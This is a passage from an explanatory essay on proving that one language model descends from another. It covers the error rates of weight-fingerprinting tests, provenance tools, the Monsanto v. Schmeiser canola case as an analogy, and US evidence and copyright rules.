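More than half of the matches are correct when the false positive rate f is below tD / (N − D), which here is 2,700 / 2,997,000, or about 0.09%. That is about one-eleventh of a 1% false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,970 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2,997 | 47% |
| 0.09% | 2,697 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 90% |
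| 0.001% | 30 | 99% |

The share of matches that are correct also depends heavily on the assumed number of descendants. At a 1% false positive rate, about 48% of matches would be correct if the repository held 30,000 descendants, but only 0.9% if it held 300.

The same test is far more useful when there is already good reason to suspect a particular model. A match multiplies the odds of descent by t/f, which is 90 here. For a model picked at random, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:11. If other evidence, such as a leaked label, had already made descent as likely as not, a match would raise the odds from 1:1 to 90:1, a probability of about 99%. This assumes the test and the earlier evidence wouldn't both be wrong for the same reason.

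The assumed true positive rate of 90% may be optimistic too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 16% of downloads to models made by continued pretraining, and HonestAGI's fingerprint detected such models only 30% of the time.

### Why a hundred pairs can't certify the test

A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 independent unrelated pairs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A perfect score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a test is accurate enough to search three million models, where a 1% error rate would produce about 30,000 false matches.

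Under the 3/n rule from the maize surveys, a test would have to make no errors on about 3,300 independent pairs of unrelated models to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.09%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 pairs, again with no errors.

Collecting that many is difficult because errors are likely to cluster by model family. If a test mistakes the base model of a large family for a descendant, it will probably make the same mistake about most of that model's derivatives. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, so one mistake about a Qwen base model could produce many thousands of false matches. Adding more Qwen fine-tunes to a benchmark would do little to reveal this risk. The benchmark needs more independently trained base models, which are much scarcer.

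A test with an exact p-value avoids this problem because its false positive rate follows from a proof. With Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test, a p-value threshold of one in a million would give about three false matches in 3 million comparisons. But the test misses a copy if someone has reordered its hidden units, so a search using only this test would mainly find copies that nobody tried to disguise.

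### A cheap screen and a stricter test

Zeng and colleagues' AWM takes up to 30 seconds to compare two models. At that speed, comparing one base model with 3 million others would take almost three years on a single graphics card, not counting the time to download the weights, so it makes sense to start with a faster method.

Suppose a quick screen passes 95% of descendants and 1% of unrelated models. This leaves 2,850 descendants and 29,970 unrelated models, which AWM could compare with the base in about 11 days. If AWM also passes 95% of the remaining descendants and 1% of the remaining unrelated models, about 2,708 descendants and 300 unrelated models are left, so 90% of the matches are correct.

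That calculation assumes that the second test is no more likely to wrongly accept an unrelated model if the first test did too. If both tests instead respond to shared training data, and the second wrongly accepts 30% of the unrelated models that passed the first, about 9,000 false matches would remain and only 23% of the matches would be correct. The second test's error rate should be measured on unrelated models that passed the first, because randomly chosen pairs would understate it.

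The short prompts of *TokenPrint* could serve as a screen, but a ranking always puts some model first, even when the true base isn't on the list. *TokenPrint* tested this by removing the true base for each of DeepSeek's five distilled models, and the top candidate was always another model from the base's developer. An investigator whose list lacked the real parent could easily base an accusation on the wrong model.

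### Cisco's kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit is a free tool that works in two stages. It first compares the models' configurations, which takes milliseconds. If that doesn't settle the matter, it calculates five measures from the weights:

- how the tokens' embeddings are arranged relative to one another
- how the sizes of the embeddings are distributed
- the values in the normalization layers
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
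- the cosine similarity of a sample of corresponding weights.

The kit combines these into one score. It leaves out any measure it can't calculate, for instance when the models have different numbers of layers. It also reports tokenizer similarity but excludes it from the score, because unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer.

The third and fourth measures resemble the evidence against Solar and Pangu, which was weak on its own. Comparing weights directly should be much more specific, but it is one of the measures that may be unusable when a model's shape has changed. The score may therefore be least reliable for heavily altered models.

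Cisco says that the first stage can "confidently" classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, but it also says, correctly, that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. Cisco reports that the kit distinguishes Open LLaMA from Llama 2, so it evidently doesn't treat every shared design as proof that models are related. Still, any shortcut based on matching architectures would need careful testing in a repository where many developers reuse the same designs.

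The kit has a scan mode for searches, which compares one model with a database of about 150 base models from more than 45 families. Searching the whole repository would require a false positive rate below 0.1% per comparison, and Cisco's benchmark is too small to show that the kit achieves this. At a rate of 0.1%, if errors were independent, a model unrelated to all 150 would have a 14% chance of matching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰). Across 3 million such models, about 420,000 would be falsely matched. The scan is better suited to a company that wants to check a few models before using them.

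### Returning a set of possible sources

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* compares all the candidate sources with one another, instead of judging each pair separately, and returns a set, which may be empty. Its simpler version works as follows.

1. Send the same prompts to the target model and all the candidates. Score a candidate 0 if its next token matches the target's and 1 if it doesn't. A candidate's average score is its distance from the target.
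2. For each candidate, subtract the average distance of the whole group and divide by a measure of how much that difference varies between prompts. The candidate with the lowest result is the closest.
3. Within each prompt, shuffle the scores among the candidates at random, then find the lowest result again. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose lowest result is at least as low as the real one.
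4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, move the closest candidate into the set and repeat the test on the rest. Otherwise, stop.

If the first test finds that no candidate stands out, the set is empty. Let M* be the true sources among the candidates, M̂ the set that the method returns and α the chosen error rate. The guarantee is

Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α,

in the limit as the number of prompts grows. With α = 0.05, the set should include every true source at least 95% of the time.

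This guarantee covers only missed sources, so a method that always returned every candidate would satisfy it. When there is no true source, any set satisfies it, including one that contains the models of ten innocent developers. By a second theorem, the method returns exactly the true sources if they are all closer to the target than every other candidate by a fixed margin. But the procedure stops at the right point only if the remaining candidates are about equally far from the target.

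The proof also treats the candidates at the smallest expected distance from the target as the "true sources", though the true sources may be different models. A grandparent is usually farther from the target than a parent, as the paper's measurements show, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover a real parent when an unrelated model is closer, as sometimes happened in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues.

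#### How the method did in practice

The researchers tested the method on 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts and pools of 5 to 100 candidates. When two of 50 candidates were true sources, the set it returned included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. In a separate test of whether a target had any source in the pool, precision and recall were both above 97%. Methods that judged each pair separately made more errors as the pools grew, because each extra candidate added another chance of a false match.

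Those results are better than the described procedure should allow. With 100,000 prompts, an agreement rate near 33% has a standard error of only about 0.15 percentage points, so an unrelated candidate that agrees with the target just one point more often than the others should produce a p-value close to 0. If all the candidates were exactly equally distant, the p-values should average about 0.5, but the paper reports an average above 0.85 for targets with no true source. The evidence for a low rate of false matches is therefore experimental, and anyone using the method should first check how often it returns an empty set for models known to be independent.

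The experiments also can't show that the error rate is low enough for a repository search. The test for the presence of a source used 100 targets without one, and most of the unrelated candidates were chosen at random instead of being close rivals. Testing 3 million targets would take 300 billion replies from the targets alone. The method is more practical for a shortlist that has already passed a weight comparison, and the paper presents provenance tools as a first step before experts examine the remaining candidates. The experts could then ask the makers of those candidates for training logs and early checkpoints, like those Upstage provided for Solar.

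## Monsanto v. Schmeiser: proof of descent in court

An investigator with a shortlist of suspect models can only ask their makers for training logs. A court can order the makers to hand over the logs, but the accuser then has to prove the claim to a judge. Canadian courts handled a similar dispute over a crop between 1998 and 2004. They established what was growing in a farmer's fields, but never how it first got there.

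Monsanto had patented a gene that let canola, a crop grown for its oil, survive the company's herbicide Roundup. The patent also covered plant cells containing the gene. Farmers who wanted this "Roundup Ready" canola paid $15 an acre and agreed not to save seed for replanting. Percy Schmeiser, a farmer in Saskatchewan, had never bought the seed or signed the agreement. Monsanto sued him and his company over their 1998 crop.

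### How the canola was sampled and tested

In *Monsanto Canada Inc. and Monsanto Company and Percy Schmeiser and Schmeiser Enterprises*, the trial judge, MacKay (2001), traced that crop to a test Schmeiser had run. In 1997 Schmeiser sprayed Roundup around the power poles beside his fields and noticed that many canola plants survived. He then sprayed about three acres of one field, and about 60% of the plants lived. His employee harvested the survivors. Schmeiser stored their seed over the winter, had a flour mill treat it against disease, and planted it in nine fields, totaling 1,030 acres, in 1998.

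Monsanto's evidence came from three sources. In 1997 its investigator took samples from the public land between the road and two of the fields. In 1998 the company obtained samples from the borders of all nine fields, then three random samples from inside each. The mill had kept some of Schmeiser's seed and gave it to Monsanto without telling him.

The main method was a grow-out test, in which a tester plants the seeds, sprays the seedlings with Roundup and counts the survivors. Monsanto's American laboratory also found the gene in all 30 leaf samples it tested from surviving plants grown from the mill's seed. The table shows how the grow-out results for that seed varied with the route it took.

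| Route of the mill's seed | Tester | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| From Monsanto through Schmeiser's lawyer, 1999 | Freisen, in Winnipeg | 95–98% |
| Directly from a grain company, 2000 | Freisen | 95–98% |
| To Schmeiser, 1999 | Schmeiser, in his yard | 63–65% |
| Through Schmeiser | Freisen | Similar to Schmeiser's result |

Freisen got both the high and the low results, so a difference between testers can't explain the gap. The low figures came only from seed that Schmeiser had handled. Someone may have mixed it with other seed, by accident or on purpose, but the results alone can't show what happened. A sealed and documented sample would have avoided the question.

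The Supreme Court of Canada's *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2004) puts the resistant share of the whole 1998 crop at 95 to 98%. The mill's seed alone couldn't establish this, because Schmeiser testified that he had mixed the treated seed with untreated seed from his granary before planting. The field samples were therefore important, and MacKay found that they represented the entire crop.

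### Challenges to the samples

Schmeiser's lawyers argued that the roadside plants and the mill's seed belonged to him and that Monsanto had obtained them unlawfully. They also said Monsanto had broken a written promise connected with the court order for samples from inside the fields. The company had promised to contact Schmeiser's lawyer first and let his representative watch. A Monsanto representative testified that Schmeiser had declined to come along, while Schmeiser testified that he wasn't allowed to.

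MacKay didn't decide whose memory was correct. In the Federal Court of Appeal's *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2002), Justice Sharlow agreed that Monsanto had not breached the order, because Schmeiser admitted knowing about the sampling beforehand and nothing suggested that he couldn't have attended. She also upheld the use of the other samples. Schmeiser's lawyer accepted that Canadian civil courts generally admit illegally obtained evidence.

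The Western Producer's *Judge didn’t rule on Schmeiser’s credibility* reports that MacKay gave weight to the agreement between several tests. Such agreement is the strongest evidence when the tests use separate samples. Repeated tests of the mill's seed could expose a laboratory error, but only the roadside and field samples could show whether that seed was typical.

### What the genetic evidence left open

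The tests showed that the plants carried Monsanto's gene and gave some information about its source. In five of the six roadside samples, every seedling survived Roundup, and Keith Downey, an expert witness for Monsanto, testified that such high survival was consistent only with plants grown from commercial seed.

Simple inheritance makes this plausible. If pollen from a neighbour's field had fertilised Schmeiser's ordinary canola, the resulting plants would have had one copy of the gene. When such a plant pollinates itself, about a quarter of its seeds inherit no copy, and those seedlings die when sprayed. A plant with two copies passes the gene to all its seeds. The roadside results therefore count against stray pollen, but they don't show whether the seed fell from a truck or someone planted it.

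Schmeiser's lawyers suggested several accidental sources, including seed blown from trucks. One neighbour testified that a bag of Roundup Ready seed had fallen from his truck and broken open in the winter of 1996–97. MacKay accepted that some seed might have reached the fields this way. But he concluded that none of the suggested sources could reasonably explain so much commercial-quality canola, relying on Downey and on an engineer's evidence about how far seed blows from a truck.

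That conclusion doesn't establish that Schmeiser obtained the seed improperly. Monsanto alleged that he somehow acquired it in 1997, but later withdrew the allegation. According to The Western Producer's *Schmeiser appeals* (2001), Monsanto didn't try to prove at trial where he got the seed. The Supreme Court called the origin of the plants "unclear".

MacKay didn't need to settle the matter, because the claim concerned only the 1998 crop. He found that Schmeiser planted seed he "knew or ought to have known" was resistant to Roundup. The evidence of Schmeiser's knowledge, which a DNA test could not have provided, was his own account of spraying the field, seeing most of the plants survive and keeping their seed.

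### The majority, the dissent and the remedy

The Supreme Court upheld the finding of infringement by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the patent covered only the gene and the cells, but held that Schmeiser had "used" them by saving, planting and selling seed that contained them. It compared the cells to patented Lego blocks, which a builder uses even if nobody has patented the finished structure. The majority considered it irrelevant whether Schmeiser had sprayed the 1998 crop with Roundup, because he could have done so whenever he needed to.

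Intention is generally irrelevant to patent infringement in Canada, but a business that possesses a patented invention is presumed to use it unless it shows otherwise. The majority suggested that a farmer might rebut that presumption by quickly arranging to remove the plants and by showing that he had no more of them than stray seed would produce. Schmeiser had instead isolated the resistant plants and multiplied them.

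Justice Arbour, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the patent was valid. But the court had earlier ruled that nobody can patent a higher life form, so she concluded that Monsanto's rights over genes and cells didn't extend to plants growing in a field. The judges disagreed about the meaning of the patent and of the word "use", so better genetic evidence would not have changed anyone's vote.

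Monsanto chose to claim Schmeiser's profits from the infringement instead of damages for its own loss. The trial court awarded it $19,832, but the Supreme Court reduced the award to zero because none of Schmeiser's profit came from the invention. He had sold the crop as animal feed and earned exactly what ordinary canola would have earned. The licence fee on 1,030 acres would have been $15,450.

### How much a match should change a judge's mind

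A judge in a civil case has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. A p-value doesn't give that probability. The likelihood ratio is more useful, because it measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

LR = P(result if the model is a descendant) / P(result if it is independent).

Multiplying the odds of descent before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, as in the repository search.

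Suppose an expert counts any p-value of 0.001 or less as a match. The test finds 80% of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of independent models, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.001 = 800. The table shows what a match would mean in three situations.

| How the accuser chose the suspect | Chance of descent before the test | Chance after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a large repository | 1 in 10,000 | 7% |
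| Had weak grounds for suspicion | 1 in 100 | 89% |
| Had strong evidence already | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

A p-value of 0.001 means that an independent model would produce a match at least this strong one time in 1,000. An expert who treats that figure as the probability that the model is independent, and so reports a 99.9% chance of copying, commits what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the first row, the model is probably independent despite the match. The last row does come to 99.9%, but only because the starting odds were even and the test finds most descendants.

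A p-value of exactly 0.001 can even be evidence against descent. On the faster test by Zhu and colleagues, every related pair had a far smaller p-value. Suppose only one descendant in 10,000 would score between 0.0005 and 0.0015 on that test. One independent pair in 1,000 would score in that range by chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1. The result divides the odds of descent by ten, although it would pass most significance thresholds.

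The ratio is also only as certain as the false positive rate. If the true rate for Zeng and colleagues' AWM were about 3%, which its perfect score doesn't rule out, a match would multiply the odds of descent by only about 30. That may not be enough if the accuser found the suspect model by searching a repository.

The two explanations being compared have to match the question before the court. Monsanto's DNA results strongly favoured "this is Roundup Ready canola" over "this is ordinary canola". They couldn't show whether the seed fell from a truck or Schmeiser obtained it secretly, because the gene is equally likely to be present either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Similarly, a perfect fingerprint match can't show whether a company downloaded a base model itself or bought a renamed copy from someone else.

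### What US courts ask of an expert's method

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the US Supreme Court listed questions that federal judges can use to assess a scientific method:

- Can other people test it, and have they done so?
- Have researchers published it and reviewed one another's work?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how experts apply it?
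- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The rule's text has stated this standard of proof since 2023.

Weight comparisons do fairly well on the first three questions. Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test has a proven false positive rate, and anyone with both sets of weights can repeat the test. Standards are the weakest point, because researchers haven't agreed on thresholds, controls or which test to use for which kind of descendant. A judge should also ask whether the published error rate covers the model in dispute. HonestAGI's fingerprint, for example, is much less reliable after continued pretraining than after fine-tuning, so a single average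 error rate would be misleading.

Proposed Rule 707, a separate rule for AI-generated evidence that is still a draft, would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May not to advance it and revised the text for further study (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. Under the draft notes, judges would consider, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output and whether independent evaluators have access to it.

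Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

The draft would probably have little effect on most fingerprint cases, because an expert who testifies about a fingerprint must already satisfy Rule 702. It could matter if a party offered an automated lineage score through an employee who had only run the software. Even then, the parties might dispute whether a fixed formula for comparing weights counts as artificial intelligence.

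### Keeping a reliable record of a model

Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. For a published model, an investigator should download the files, note the source and time, and calculate a digest with a hash function. Each expert can recalculate the digest before testing. If it matches, the expert has the same file, so a conflict like the one in Freisen's seed results would not arise.

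The digest can't show that one model descends from another. Changing a single weight produces a completely different digest, so even a lightly fine-tuned copy won't have the same digest as its base. The digest also can't show that a file came from the company that supposedly published it. The investigator needs the repository's records or a witness for that.

The files a company hands over in court may not contain the model that customers used. To check, an examiner could run the model in those files on prompts that the accuser had already sent to the service and compare the replies. Even the same model might reply differently if the service adds a system prompt or picks tokens randomly, so the examiner would also need the service's settings and deployment logs from the date the prompts were sent.

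In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and a judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. The most useful items would be early checkpoints, training logs, the code that loaded the starting weights, and download records. A company might routinely delete its checkpoints, so an accuser should ask it to preserve them as soon as a dispute is likely.

A developer may refuse to give its confidential weights to a competitor's expert. A neutral examiner could solve this problem, and US federal judges can appoint their own experts. The examiner could receive both models under seal, run tests and controls the parties had agreed on in advance, and report only the results. Both sides should be able to watch, which would avoid an argument like the one over who could attend the sampling of Schmeiser's fields.

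### Copyright or contract

The Canadian courts could leave the origin of the plants undecided because Monsanto had a patent, and a defendant can infringe a patent without copying anything. A developer who releases model weights usually relies on a licence instead, and the licence's force depends on whether copyright protects the weights.

Whether US copyright protects model weights is unsettled. Copyright protects original expression by a human author, but software sets the weights automatically to reduce prediction errors. A developer could answer that people chose the architecture, training data and training method, and that the weights result from those choices. A court might still decide that such choices produce a useful machine component rather than a work of authorship.

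If copyright does apply, the developer must prove copying, and independent creation is a complete defence however similar the two works are. Evidence that two models share inherited weights would bear directly on whether copying occurred, while similar behaviour caused by shared training data would not prove it.

Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Conditions such as Kimi K2.5's display requirement would be harder to enforce against later users. Suppose one company accepts a licence, downloads a model, renames it and passes it to a second company that never sees the terms. The developer could sue the second company for copyright infringement even if that company acted innocently. A contract claim would normally be possible only against the first company, which the developer would need download records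 or messages to identify.
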